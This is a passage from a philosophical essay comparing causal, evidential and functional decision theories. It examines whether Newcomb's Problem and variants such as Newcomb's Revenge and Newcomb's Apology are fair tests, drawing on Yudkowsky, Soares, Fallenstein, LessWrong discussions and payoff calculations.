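A problem can be unfair even if everyone who made the same choice has received the same payoff. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. Unknown to them, vaccine B causes a month of illness in people with one genotype but only a day in people with another, and everyone who has taken it so far had the first genotype. Once these facts are known, people with the second genotype would be foolish to take vaccine A, even though each vaccine has so far had only one outcome.

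For this reason he applies the condition to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. No step of the mechanism may refer to anything about the agent except what she chooses in some decision. Newcomb's Problem satisfies this condition. The mechanism uses her choice at 7 a.m., when the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and again at 8 a.m., when she takes one box or two. The predictor who reads a gene may have just as good a record, but that mechanism fails the condition because it refers to her genes.

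Nozick's original version also fails, because under its rule about random choices, someone who one-boxes on a coin toss gets less than someone who one-boxes after thinking about it. Yudkowsky noticed this and stipulated a predictor that is equally reliable however someone decides.

He also describes a narrower class of problems, which he thinks defenders of CDT regard as fair. In these action-determined problems, the mechanism responds to nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed. This excludes Newcomb's Problem, where the predictor responds to an act she has not yet performed. Yudkowsky admits that there is "a scent of justice" in holding people to account only for what they have done, and that no agent can outperform a follower of CDT on action-determined problems.

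Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria for the wider class of decision-determined problems. She knows the mechanism of each problem she faces, works out the payoff of each choice, and makes the choice with the best payoff. She one-boxes in Newcomb's Problem. Yudkowsky claims that no other agent can systematically outperform her on problems in this class.

### Behaviour in the dilemma at hand

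The predictor in Newcomb's Revenge also considers only a decision, not the reasons for it. Whether the problem is decision-determined therefore depends on which decisions a mechanism may refer to. Yudkowsky allows only decisions that the agent is certain to make at some point in the same dilemma. An agent in Newcomb's Revenge may never face Newcomb's Problem, so Newcomb's Revenge isn't decision-determined by this definition.

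The limit affects Geropy's comparison, which puts each agent through both problems and adds up the money. If we treat the pair as one long dilemma, the agent is certain to face Newcomb's Problem in it, so the pair is decision-determined and fair by Yudkowsky's definition. Over the whole dilemma, one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem brings $1,001,000 and two-boxing brings $1,002,000. Gloria knows the whole mechanism, so she two-boxes in both parts and ties with the follower of CDT instead of losing.

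Yudkowsky and Soares describe fairness in two different ways in their 2017 paper. Early on, they reply to the charge that Newcomb's Problem rewards irrationality. They agree that a problem is unfair if it directly rewards or punishes people for their decision procedures, but they deny that it is unfair to reward or punish people "for predictions about their actions". The predictor pays everyone who predictably takes one box, so in their view the problem punishes two-boxers and not rational agents. This passage doesn't limit which actions the predictions may concern. If they had written nothing else about fairness, Newcomb's Revenge would count as fair, and it would be hard to reject Schwarz's claim that it is completely analogous to Newcomb's Problem.

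The paper defines fairness more carefully near the end, where a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Newcomb's Revenge fails this test because the million depends on how she would behave in a different dilemma.

Yudkowsky and Soares had such cases in mind, since in the same discussion they mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's Problem. This is the single-box version of Newcomb's Revenge, and they published it before Geropy described the inverse problem in 2019 and Schwarz presented Newcomb's Revenge in 2022. They accept that followers of FDT would do badly there, but point out that for any decision theory, someone can design a problem that punishes its followers for behaving rationally in another problem. For instance, followers of CDT would do badly in a game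 that punishes everyone who takes $100 in a separate puzzle where CDT recommends taking it.

So defenders of FDT did not invent the restriction to escape Schwarz's objection. We still need a reason to accept it, and the early passage suggests one. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unfair to reward a decision procedure because agents control what they do but not which procedure they implement. An agent in Newcomb's Revenge controls how many boxes she takes now. On FDT's own account, she does not control what she would do in Newcomb's Problem, because that is a separate output of her decision function. The reason for excluding payments for theories is therefore also a reason for excluding payments for behaviour in other problems.

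### From acts to theories

We can arrange the problems by what fixes the payoff, starting with the agent's act and ending with her theory.

| What fixes the payoff | Example | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? | Fair by the 2017 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she does | Pressing one of two buttons, worth $1,000 and $10,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What she does, and a forecast of it | Newcomb's Problem | No | Yes | Yes |
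| What she does, and a forecast of what she would do in another problem | Newcomb's Revenge, Newcomb's Apology | No | No | No |
| Her theory or method of deciding | The kicking mind reader, the Alphabetical Box | No | No | No |

The predictor in Newcomb's Revenge ignores the agent's reasons, as Newcomb's predictor does, so the problem's defenders are right that the usual complaint about prejudice against a theory doesn't apply. But as with the kicking mind reader, someone who understands exactly how the predictor works still can't do anything, when the time comes, to get the better treatment. The problem is unfair by the 2017 definition because it rewards or punishes an act that the agent isn't choosing.

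A predictor might also base its prediction on a fixed trait. The gene-reader does this, and the Alignment Forum post that contrasted straight and counterfactual predictors adds a predictor that uses nationality. Suppose Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor fills the opaque box for Scots. A follower of FDT takes both boxes whatever her nationality, because her decision doesn't affect it. These cases belong in the last row of the table, with the trait in place of the theory.

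If the Scots in the nationality case one-box *because* they follow something like FDT, the predictor might be detecting the algorithm they run without working out its output. A follower of FDT who knows this should take both boxes. The opaque box is full because she follows FDT, whichever boxes she takes, so she leaves with $1,001,000. This predictor rewards FDT itself, so by the 2017 definition it is as unfair as one that punishes FDT.

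An observer could have trouble telling such a predictor from Newcomb's. Both predict that followers of FDT will one-box, and both have an excellent record as long as those followers do. But once the Scots understand that the predictor only checks which algorithm they run, they take both boxes and its predictions about them fail. A predictor that models their reasoning would have foreseen the change.

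### Problems built around someone else's choice

The definitions so far exclude predictors that look at the agent's theory. In 2012, the LessWrong user drnickbone found a way to disadvantage followers of TDT without looking at the agent. *Problematic Problems for TDT* begins with a plainly unfair case called Discrimination, in which the opaque box is empty if the predictor detects that the agent is running TDT. It then describes two problems that seem fair.

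In Problem 1, the agent faces the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. A predictor known to be truthful tells her that it has simulated an agent that follows TDT in this same problem. The predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxed, and nothing if the simulated agent two-boxed.

A follower of TDT reasons that whatever she decides, the simulated agent decided too. Two-boxing would get her $1,000 and one-boxing would get her $1,000,000, so she one-boxes. Everyone else can work out that the simulated agent one-boxed and that the opaque box is therefore full, so they take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the transparent box held just under a million dollars instead, they would get almost twice as much as the follower of TDT. A follower of FDT would be in the same position if the predictor had simulated FDT.

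The mechanism depends only on the simulated agent and on which boxes the real agent takes. Anyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000 and anyone who two-boxes gets $1,001,000, so the problem is decision-determined. It is even action-determined under a literal reading of Yudkowsky's definition, yet the agent who follows TDT still ends up with less than everyone else. She couldn't have done better by changing her mind, because the simulated agent would have changed its mind too.

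Problem 1 doesn't put every theory at a disadvantage. If the predictor simulates a follower of CDT, the simulated agent two-boxes, so the opaque box is empty. Nobody can then get more than $1,000, which is what followers of CDT get.

Problem 2 is more general. The agent must take exactly one of ten closed boxes. The predictor has repeatedly simulated a follower of TDT in this problem and put a million dollars in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tie, the million goes in the one with the lowest number.

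Suppose the simulated agent takes box *i* with probability $p_i$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest of them can't exceed one tenth, and a real follower of TDT has at most that chance of winning:

$$P(\text{win})=\min_i p_i\le \tfrac{1}{10}$$

Her best option is to pick a box at random. She is then equally likely to pick any of the ten boxes, so the million goes in box 1, and she finds it one time in ten. Everyone else can follow this reasoning, pick box 1 and be certain of the money. With a thousand boxes, her chance would fall to one in a thousand, but everyone else would still be certain to win. The argument uses nothing specific to TDT, so the predictor could do the same to CDT, EDT or FDT by simulating an agent that follows that theory.

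### Is the disadvantage hidden in the information?

Some of drnickbone's readers thought that Problem 1 amounted to Discrimination. One of them said that followers of TDT get boxes whose contents depend on their choice, while everyone else gets two full boxes. That reader imagined TDT-prime, a theory identical to TDT except that the predictor doesn't recognise it as a duplicate, and argued that followers of TDT-prime would two-box and win. Another reader attributed the difference to what the agents know, since anyone who doesn't follow TDT knows that she isn't the simulated agent, whereas a follower of TDT can't rule out that she is.

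We could therefore patch the 2017 definition by requiring that a problem give every agent the same information about whether she is being simulated. But one reader had already found a variant that makes this patch look inadequate. The predictor tosses a coin and simulates a follower of CDT on heads and a follower of TDT on tails. As before, it fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes. Followers of the two theories now have the same chance of being simulated.

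Followers of TDT one-box, and followers of CDT two-box. The average winnings are

$$\text{TDT: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000)=500{,}000$$

$$\text{CDT: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}001{,}000)=501{,}000$$

(The commenter gave $500,500 for CDT, by an arithmetic error.) Followers of CDT win slightly more than followers of TDT, although the predictor treats the two theories alike. If followers of TDT copied those of CDT, both groups would get $1,000.

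Another reader objected that the example doesn't reflect well on CDT. If followers of CDT one-boxed too, everyone would get $1 million. Given what the other group does, each group is $499,000 better off if its own theory recommends one-boxing. The followers of CDT forgo that gain but still benefit from the other group's one-boxing. A defender of CDT won't call this a mistake, because the real agent can't affect the simulation, but the example does show that doing better than other people is different from doing as well as you can.

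One of drnickbone's readers proposed calling a problem unfair to an agent when the most that agent can win is less than some other possible agent would win. For example, if followers of CDT got a billion dollars for showing up to Newcomb's Problem, a follower of TDT should still one-box and leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. By this definition, Problems 1 and 2 are unfair to TDT, and Newcomb's Revenge is unfair to one-boxers, who can't get more than the $1,000 they leave with.

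### A fair problem that defeats each theory

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem. Fallenstein worked in provability logic, which studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. She called a problem fair if any two agents who take the same action receive the same outcome. This definition expresses the condition displayed above in a formal language.

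For any theory *T* that fits this framework, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem. Let *t* be the act that *T* recommends in that problem. The payoffs are

$$U(a)=\begin{cases}\text{second-best outcome} & \text{if } C(a)=t\\ \text{best outcome} & \text{if } C(a)\neq t\end{cases}$$

A follower of *T* chooses *t* and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent who always makes some other choice, without thinking about it, gets the best one. The problem is fair by Fallenstein's definition because the payoff depends only on the act.

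The construction looks circular, because the payoffs depend on what *T* recommends and *T*'s recommendation depends on the payoffs. Fallenstein deals with this by letting a theory refer to its problem only through statements about what is provable. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the recommendation exists and is unique up to provable equivalence. So no theory in this framework, including the formal version of updateless decision theory (a close relative of FDT), does best on every fair problem.

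Fallenstein also proved a more encouraging result for that theory. For every provably fair problem, there is a finite set of true axioms that would let the theory reach the best available outcome if added to its assumptions. Without them, the theory can't prove which act has the best outcome. The strengthened theory can still fail, because it has an evil problem of its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a simple case of this kind in a footnote. Someone keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, may win. They consider this unfair to Fiona and suggest comparing her result with Carl's in a game where players must act differently from Carl. But they have no general method for converting a problem aimed at one theory into the equivalent problem for another, and they admit that they lack a formal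 criterion of fairness.

These constructions weaken the claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals on every fair problem. Under a literal reading of the 2017 definition, the game against Fiona is fair, and she loses it. If we narrow the definition to exclude every such case, we need a reason other than FDT's losing. We could reasonably require equal treatment of the theories, but the coin-toss variant meets at least one version of that requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares made a more guarded claim. They wrote that they had not managed to construct an *intuitively* fair problem in which FDT loses, which describes only their intuitions and their searches so far.

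Newcomb's Revenge is still not a fair test of FDT. It doesn't meet the current definition of a fair problem, and the proposed fixes would only make that definition stricter.

### Does each theory choose its own definition?

A defender of CDT may think the argument goes wrong much earlier. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that Newcomb's Problem is clearly unfair on another reasonable definition, because taking both boxes is the most useful option in the causal sense and the predictor punishes people for being the sort who take it. The commenter also says that each theory defines expected utility in its own way and therefore comes out best by its own standard.

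Yudkowsky himself supplies some of the evidence for this charge. He says that CDT agents excel on action-determined problems because CDT lets them consider exactly the influences that such problems allow. He then builds Gloria to excel on decision-determined problems in the same way. If a theory does best on the problems that match it, its success there tells us little.

A defender of EDT could likewise call a problem fair whenever the act is good evidence of the payoff. The gene-reader's problem would then be fair. If the correlation holds for followers of FDT, nearly all of them take both boxes and leave with only $1,000, while nearly all followers of EDT leave with a million. Defenders of FDT reply that the gene decides who gets the million and that nobody's decision affects her genes. Yudkowsky says something similar about a gene that causes both gum-chewing and fatal abscesses. Chewing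 gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people who have the gene, so they are right to chew even though people who don't chew live longer on average. This is a good reply, but defenders of CDT give the same kind of reply about the opaque box. Defenders of both theories excuse their followers' losses by saying that the choice could not have affected the payoff, but they disagree about what a choice can affect.

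This disagreement also affects the proposal about winning as much as you can. A follower of CDT who two-boxes in Newcomb's Problem thinks that she won as much as she could, because the opaque box was empty and she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares think that she could have won a million by one-boxing. So she would count Newcomb's Problem as unfair on that definition, and they would not.

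Yudkowsky has a reply that doesn't depend on taking sides. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since a mechanism that refers to an agent's act can refer instead to her choice. Decision-determined problems therefore include all the problems that defenders of CDT call fair, and he argues that Gloria does as well as CDT on those and better on some of the others. If that were right, defenders of CDT could not answer Newcomb's Problem with a fair problem on which CDT does better. But Problem 1 seems to be an exception, since it literally fits his definition of action-determined and followers of TDT get $1,000 less in it than followers of CDT. The reply works only if we can exclude problems built around a simulation of one particular theory.

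Yudkowsky and Soares think it begs the question to say that Newcomb's Problem rewards irrationality, because the two sides dispute whether one-boxing is irrational. We can say it of a problem that rewards choosing by alphabetical order, because that method gives bad results almost everywhere else. They are right about Newcomb's Problem, but anyone who calls it fair and then counts it as evidence for FDT begs the question in the same way.

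Another commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests dropping the word "fair" and asking which theory gives better results over a larger class of problems. We would then have to decide how much each problem counts, and someone who cares about the present choice may not care how a theory performs elsewhere.

Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge still differ in a way that doesn't rely on FDT's idea of what a choice affects. In Newcomb's Problem, the agent's present choice bears on the million according to EDT and FDT, though in different senses, but not according to CDT. In Newcomb's Revenge, it doesn't bear on the million according to CDT or FDT, or according to EDT if the agent already knows what she would do in Newcomb's Problem. So Newcomb's Problem at least tests a disputed choice, whereas all three theories recommend the same act in Newcomb's Revenge.

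A defender of CDT can reply that only causal influence matters, and that neither agent has any causal influence over the million when she chooses. On that assumption, Schwarz is right that the cases are completely analogous. But if the defender excuses the two-boxer's loss in Newcomb's Problem because the two-boxer had no causal influence over the million, she has to excuse the one-boxer's loss in Newcomb's Revenge for the same reason. So she can use Newcomb's Revenge to answer the objection that CDT must be wrong because its followers end up poorer, but not to show that FDT is wrong.

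## Newcomb's Revenge when the modelled agent knows the truth

When a follower of FDT faces Newcomb's Revenge, nothing she decides can get her the million, because the predictor has already worked out what she would do in Newcomb's Problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that if the predictor did this by running a model of her, the modelled agent also made a decision, and that decision settled what went into the box. The poster argues that the modelled agent one-boxes only because she is mistaken about which problem she is in. If she knew the truth, she would two-box and the real agent would get the million.

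### Two decisions and four outcomes

The poster begins with rules for comparing decision theories. Predictors may simulate an agent perfectly, but they may respond only to what the simulated agent does, not to the theory she follows. The agent must know everything about the set-up in advance, including what kinds of simulation she might be in. She may be unsure whether she is real or simulated, as long as her probabilities are accurate.

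In Newcomb's Revenge, a follower of FDT decides both as the real agent and as the modelled agent. The real agent hears that she is in Newcomb's Revenge, while the modelled agent hears that she is in Newcomb's Problem. The decision function therefore receives different inputs and can give different outputs.

| Modelled agent (hears "Newcomb's Problem") | Real agent (hears "Newcomb's Revenge") | Real agent's winnings |
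|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | One-boxes | $0 |
| One-boxes | Two-boxes | $1,000 |
| Two-boxes | One-boxes | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes | Two-boxes | $1,001,000 |

The payoffs are the same as in Schwarz's version, but the modelled agent's act is now a choice that someone makes rather than a fixed fact about the real agent. An FDT agent who knows how the money depends on both choices two-boxes both as the modelled agent and as the real one, and gets $1,001,000, as a CDT agent does.

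Modelled agents in Newcomb's Problem have false beliefs too, if they think there are real boxes in front of them. That mistake is harmless, because a modelled agent expects one-boxing to lead to a million dollars and it does, for the real agent. In Newcomb's Revenge, the modelled agent has been told the opposite of what her choice does, because her one-boxing leaves the real agent's box empty.

One comment in defence of the post compares this to telling someone that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing when the reverse is true. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. "Bad Decision Theory", which always picks the opposite of what CDT recommends, gets the $10, but nobody would count this in its favour. The comparison fits the modelled agent well, but the real agent in Newcomb's Revenge, who ends up poorer, believes nothing false.

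### Why the modelled agent would two-box

The real agent has an obvious reason to two-box, but the modelled agent doesn't seem to be in the problem, so she needs a reason to care about its payoffs. She could have one in two ways.

The modelled agent might suspect that she is in a model. If Newcomb's Revenge is the only problem anyone really faces, then any agent who is told she is in Newcomb's Problem can infer that she is in a predictor's model and that two-boxing will fill the real agent's box.

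Or she might be updateless, meaning that she chooses the policy that looks best before she observes anything and keeps to it afterwards. In the same world, the best policy is to two-box whatever she hears, and she would do so even if she later became certain that she was real. The version of FDT that chooses policies can work this way if her picture of the world includes both problems. A follower of FDT who is neither updateless nor in any doubt would one-box, even inside the model.

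Bentham's Bulldog has two objections to the suggestion that you might be the simulation. First, he knows he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. Second, decision theory generally assumes agents are self-interested, so a simulated agent would care about herself and not about someone outside the simulation.

Readers of his essay on LessWrong replied to the first objection that if he can tell he isn't the simulation, and this affects what he does, then the simulation will predict him badly. But an unconscious model could follow the same steps as he does, including the step "I am conscious", and reach the same decision. The prediction would then be accurate even though he is right that he isn't the simulation. His objection therefore works against agents who rely on thinking they might be simulated, but not against updateless agents, who don't need to think this.

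The answer also depends on what the simulation is like. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, thinks that reliably predicting this choice would require a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of the person. The person couldn't rule out being the copy, and if she were, her decision would affect the predictor through ordinary causation.

One LessWrong reader replied that he isn't selfish in this sense, and that if he were in a simulation he would want the version of himself outside to be happy too. Another reader imagined a copying machine that makes two copies of a person, one of whom can have a scoop of ice cream or let the other have two. Before the copying, a selfish follower of CDT wants whichever copy gets the choice to give the ice cream away, since she might be either of them. Afterwards, the copy with the choice keeps the single scoop. A modelled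 agent who is selfish in this way wouldn't two-box to enrich the real agent. The poster counts only the real agent's money in the four outcomes, and so assumes that the modelled agent wants her to have it.

### Does a model that knows the truth still predict anything?

A reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* asked how the modelled agent could know that she wasn't really facing Newcomb's Problem. Telling her this would be like telling her that she is a simulation. Her choice would then be poor evidence of what the real person would do in Newcomb's Problem, which is what the predictor wants to know.

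The reply in the thread was that nobody tells the modelled agent she is a simulation. She knows only that she might be one, and so does a real person who hears the same words. If they have the same correct uncertainty, they will act alike, and the forecast will be accurate.

The reader answered that this isn't enough to make an agent give one answer to Newcomb's predictor and a different answer to the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge. I think the reader is right

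 about this. Someone who hears "Newcomb's Problem" and doesn't know which predictor is behind it has to give both the same answer, and the best answer depends on how common each predictor is. If Newcomb's Problem makes up more than the break-even share of encounters, just over half, a well-informed follower of FDT one-boxes when she hears those words. She then gets only $1,000 whenever she really meets Newcomb's Revenge, although nobody has deceived her or her model.

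The poster is wrong that FDT loses in Newcomb's Revenge only when the agent is deceived. A follower of FDT with accurate beliefs gets the better average payoff, but she doesn't get the million every time. If 60% of encounters are Newcomb's Problem and the predictors never err, she one-boxes and averages $600,400, against $401,000 for a two-boxer. If only 40% are, she two-boxes and averages $601,000, as a follower of CDT does, but she gets only $1,000 in each real Newcomb's Problem.

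An agent who could tell the simulations apart would do better still. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes an agent who one-boxes if she detects that she is in the simulation run for Newcomb's problem and two-boxes if she is real. She would get $1,001,000, but only by making the predictor wrong about her. If she also two-boxed in the simulation run for Newcomb's Revenge, she would get $1,001,000 there too. Nobody would notice that the forecast was wrong, because she never makes the choice it was about.

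The poster's rule also leaves out people who haven't heard of Newcomb's Revenge when the predictor examines them. To find out what such a person would do in Newcomb's Problem, a predictor has to model them without that knowledge. An accurate model therefore includes the modelled agent's false belief, and a follower of FDT would one-box in it.

The reader who raised the objection also saw no reason for an AI system to assume that its estimates of how common each problem is are right. People are unlikely to meet such predictors, but AI systems might well meet them. If a follower of FDT thinks the share of Newcomb's Problems is 60% when it is really 40%, the mistake lowers its average payoff from $601,000 to $400,600.

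### Mini Newcomb and Bloody Revenge

Stakes matter as well as frequencies. An example in the same thread pairs "Mini Newcomb", with $1 in the transparent box and up to $1,000 in the opaque one, with "Bloody Revenge", where the amounts are $1 million and $1 billion. The predictor in Bloody Revenge fills the opaque box if the agent would two-box in Mini Newcomb.

If Mini Newcomb is the only problem around, a follower of FDT one-boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $1. Now suppose she is equally likely to face either problem and takes both boxes whenever she really is in Bloody Revenge. Her expected winnings depend on what she does when she hears "Mini Newcomb":

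$$EV(\text{one box}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000)=500{,}500$$

$$EV(\text{two boxes}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}001{,}000{,}000)=500{,}500{,}000.50$$

So she two-boxes. She gives up $999 if Mini Newcomb is real and gains $1 billion if it is only part of a forecast for Bloody Revenge. Her answer would change even if Bloody Revenge were very unlikely. If *q* is its probability, she two-boxes when

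$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000\,q > 999\,(1-q)$$

or when *q* is above roughly one in a million.

The commenter concludes that we can't ask what FDT recommends in Mini Newcomb on its own. We first have to specify which problems the agent might face and how much weight each one has, and tell the agent. That is a reasonable way to apply the theory, but it means that followers of FDT one-box in Newcomb's Problem only if they have certain beliefs about what else might happen. It also makes their choices sensitive to remote possibilities with very large payoffs. An equally likely problem that paid one-boxers equally large amounts would cancel the effect of Bloody Revenge, but the agent would need some reason to think the two were equally likely.

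### Causal decision theory with the same doubt

If an agent might be the simulation, a follower of CDT has a reason to one-box in Newcomb's Problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the simplest case. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is real and that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

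$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000)-\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000)=499{,}500$$

She doesn't need to be that unsure, because one-boxing is better whenever her probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This holds only if she cares about the real agent's money, as the modelled agent in Newcomb's Revenge also must.

She still doesn't reason like a follower of FDT, because she thinks she controls either the prediction or the real act, but not both, and she weighs the two possibilities.

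We can extend the calculation to a world that contains both Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge. Suppose each predictor runs one perfect simulation, and a share *w* of encounters are Newcomb's Problem. Someone who hears "Newcomb's Problem" could be in any of three positions.

| Who she might be | Relative frequency | Gain from one-boxing instead of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's predictor's simulation | *w* | $1,000,000 |
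| The real agent in Newcomb's Problem | *w* | −$1,000 |
| The simulation in Newcomb's Revenge | 1 − *w* | −$1,000,000 |

If she sets her probabilities in proportion to these frequencies, she one-boxes when

$$1{,}000{,}000\,w-1{,}000\,w-1{,}000{,}000\,(1-w)>0$$

or when *w* is above 1,000,000/1,999,000. This is exactly the break-even share for one-boxers and two-boxers, so she makes the same choice as an updateless follower of FDT and earns the same average.

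The match depends on how she sets her probabilities. Philosophers disagree about how to do this in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember an earlier waking. "Thirders" give more probability to worlds with more of the moments they might be in, as the calculation above does. "Halfers" say waking is no evidence about the coin, since it would have happened either way. A halfer who hears "Newcomb's Problem" keeps probability *w* for the world of Newcomb's Problem and splits *w* between the real agent and the simulation. She one-boxes only when *w* is above about 0.667. If *w* is 0.6, she two-boxes and averages $401,000 instead of $600,400.

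The choice between the halfer and thirder views matters less in Newcomb's Problem by itself. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin, decides at random whether to fill the box if it lands heads, and simulates the agent if it lands tails, so it is right 75% of the time. A halfer gives probability 1/4 to being the simulation and a thirder gives 1/3, but one-boxing is far better with either probability.

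They also prove, more generally, that when the rest of the world depends smoothly enough on the agent's policy, there are reasonable probabilities about who she is that make the best advance policy acceptable to CDT. But CDT may accept other policies too. In one of their examples, a woman and her twin must decide whether to testify against each other. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88. CDT also accepts always testifying and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy. Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge don't have this complication, because the best act in each of the three positions doesn't depend on what the others do. The result doesn't cover predictors who react to arbitrarily small changes in a policy, such as one who leaves the box empty if there is any chance that the agent will decide at random.

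An agent can reasonably doubt whether she is real only if the predictor works by simulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates people's thoughts. If a simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated, CDT recommends one-boxing. A predictor could also be accurate enough to create Newcomb's Problem by using ordinary statistical patterns that link what people are like to what they choose. In that case, nobody has a reason to think she is a simulation, and Neal holds that two-boxing is correct.

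A predictor in Newcomb's Revenge could also use statistics. It might infer from someone's exam answers that she would one-box in Newcomb's Problem, and so leave her box empty. There would be no modelled agent to deceive or inform, so the poster's reply wouldn't apply.

Where the reply applies, it makes FDT look less distinctive. One commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that, under the poster's rules, CDT and FDT recommend the same acts, because a follower of CDT with accurate beliefs allows for the chance that she is the simulation. Yet the poster gives CDT only $1,000 in Newcomb's Problem. If followers of both theories are equally unsure whether they are real, and care about the real agent, followers of CDT get the million there too. FDT keeps its advantage only in cases where a follower of CDT is sure that she is real, and only if FDT's followers are updateless or see their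 act and the prediction as outputs of one function.

### Newcomb's Apology

The poster also argues that, even if we count problems in which the modelled agent is deceived, every such problem that favours one theory has a counterpart that favours its rival. The counterpart of Newcomb's Revenge is Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor fills the opaque box for people who would *one-box* in Newcomb's Problem.

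If we give Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology equal weight, they cancel, since each side totals $1,002,000 over the two. The poster says the two characters who pay people for following CDT or FDT also cancel. That leaves only problems like the original Newcomb's Problem, in which one-boxers win.

The arithmetic is right, but other selections give different results.

| Problems, each counted once | One-boxer's total | Two-boxer's total |
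|---|---|---|
| Revenge and Apology | $1,002,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Newcomb's Problem and Revenge | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Newcomb's Problem and Apology | $2,001,000 | $2,000 |
| All three | $2,002,000 | $1,003,000 |

Pairing Newcomb's Revenge with Newcomb's Problem, as Geropy did, almost cancels the problem that was supposed to decide the matter.

We can write the comparison for any weights. Let *n*, *r* and *a* be the weights of Newcomb's Problem, Revenge and Apology. The one-boxer's average lead is

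$$999{,}000\,n-1{,}000{,}000\,r+1{,}000{,}000\,a$$

so one-boxers do better when *r* is less than *a* + 0.999*n*. The poster therefore doesn't need Revenge and Apology to have exactly equal weights. It is enough that Revenge doesn't outweigh the Apology by almost the full weight of Newcomb's Problem.

### What could justify the weights?

One reason to pair Revenge with the Apology is that their descriptions differ only in whether the predictor pays for one-boxing or for two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem. If we know nothing that favours either version, it seems natural to weight them equally.

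We should then make the same change to Newcomb's Problem, which gives us the predictor who pays for two-boxing in the problem the agent is actually facing. Followers of all three theories get $1,001,000 from it, so it doesn't cancel the one-boxers' lead in the original. Over all four problems, one-boxers total $3,003,000 and two-boxers $2,004,000, a difference of $999,000, the same as in Newcomb's Problem alone. This supports the poster's pairing better than the fact alone that Revenge and Apology cancel.

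But this depends on how we describe the problems. Someone who follows Schwarz and swaps the disposition the predictor favours, rather than the act it pays for, will pair Newcomb's Problem with Newcomb's Revenge. Both descriptions are accurate, and if we know nothing about the predictors, we have no reason to prefer either.

The poster connects the issue to the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, which show that all learning methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem gets equal weight. The poster thinks something similar happens if we allow any kind of deception or any payment for following a theory, because people can then invent a problem in which their preferred theory does best. The remedy is a prior, which is the set of probabilities we give the problems before looking at the results.

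A prior solves the difficulty, but symmetry can't justify that prior. If every problem had an equally weighted counterpart that reversed its result, Newcomb's Problem would cancel out too. The poster instead gives Newcomb's Problem weight because, they argue, we normally judge a rule in worlds where people are mostly right about their situation. For example, we don't give up the rule against torture just because someone can imagine five-dimensional beings who secretly enjoy it.

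That is a good reason to give little weight to the deceptive version of Newcomb's Revenge, but it applies equally to the Apology, so the claim that the two cancel out adds nothing. The reason also doesn't show how much weight Newcomb's Problem deserves, since a world without deception could still contain very few predictors. The poster expects critics to call Newcomb's Problem contrived as well, and uses more everyday cases to support it.

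A follower of FDT who knows the weights can use them when she decides, whoever supplies them. If only Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge exist and they are equally common, she two-boxes whenever she hears "Newcomb's Problem" and earns what a follower of CDT earns. If the Apology is equally common too, she one-boxes and earns more than a follower of CDT who is sure that she herself is real.

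## Does being richer show that a choice was rational?

The winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers are evidence about their theories only if being richer is a sign of having chosen well. Many one-boxers think it is. David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers had begun to taunt two-boxers like him by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart.

### The argument and its premises

The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument turns the taunt into a reason to reject CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, discusses a version that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave in 2012. In slightly different words, it runs:

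1. In Newcomb's Problem, people who one-box get more on average than people who two-box.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational. Defenders of CDT usually accept the first two premises, which follow from the description of the problem, but they reject the move from step 4 to the conclusion. That move assumes that it is irrational to choose an option if the people who choose it do worse on average.

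Wells argues in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that this assumption begs the question. The average return on each act is the value that EDT assigns to it, so advice to maximise average return in this sense is advice to follow EDT.

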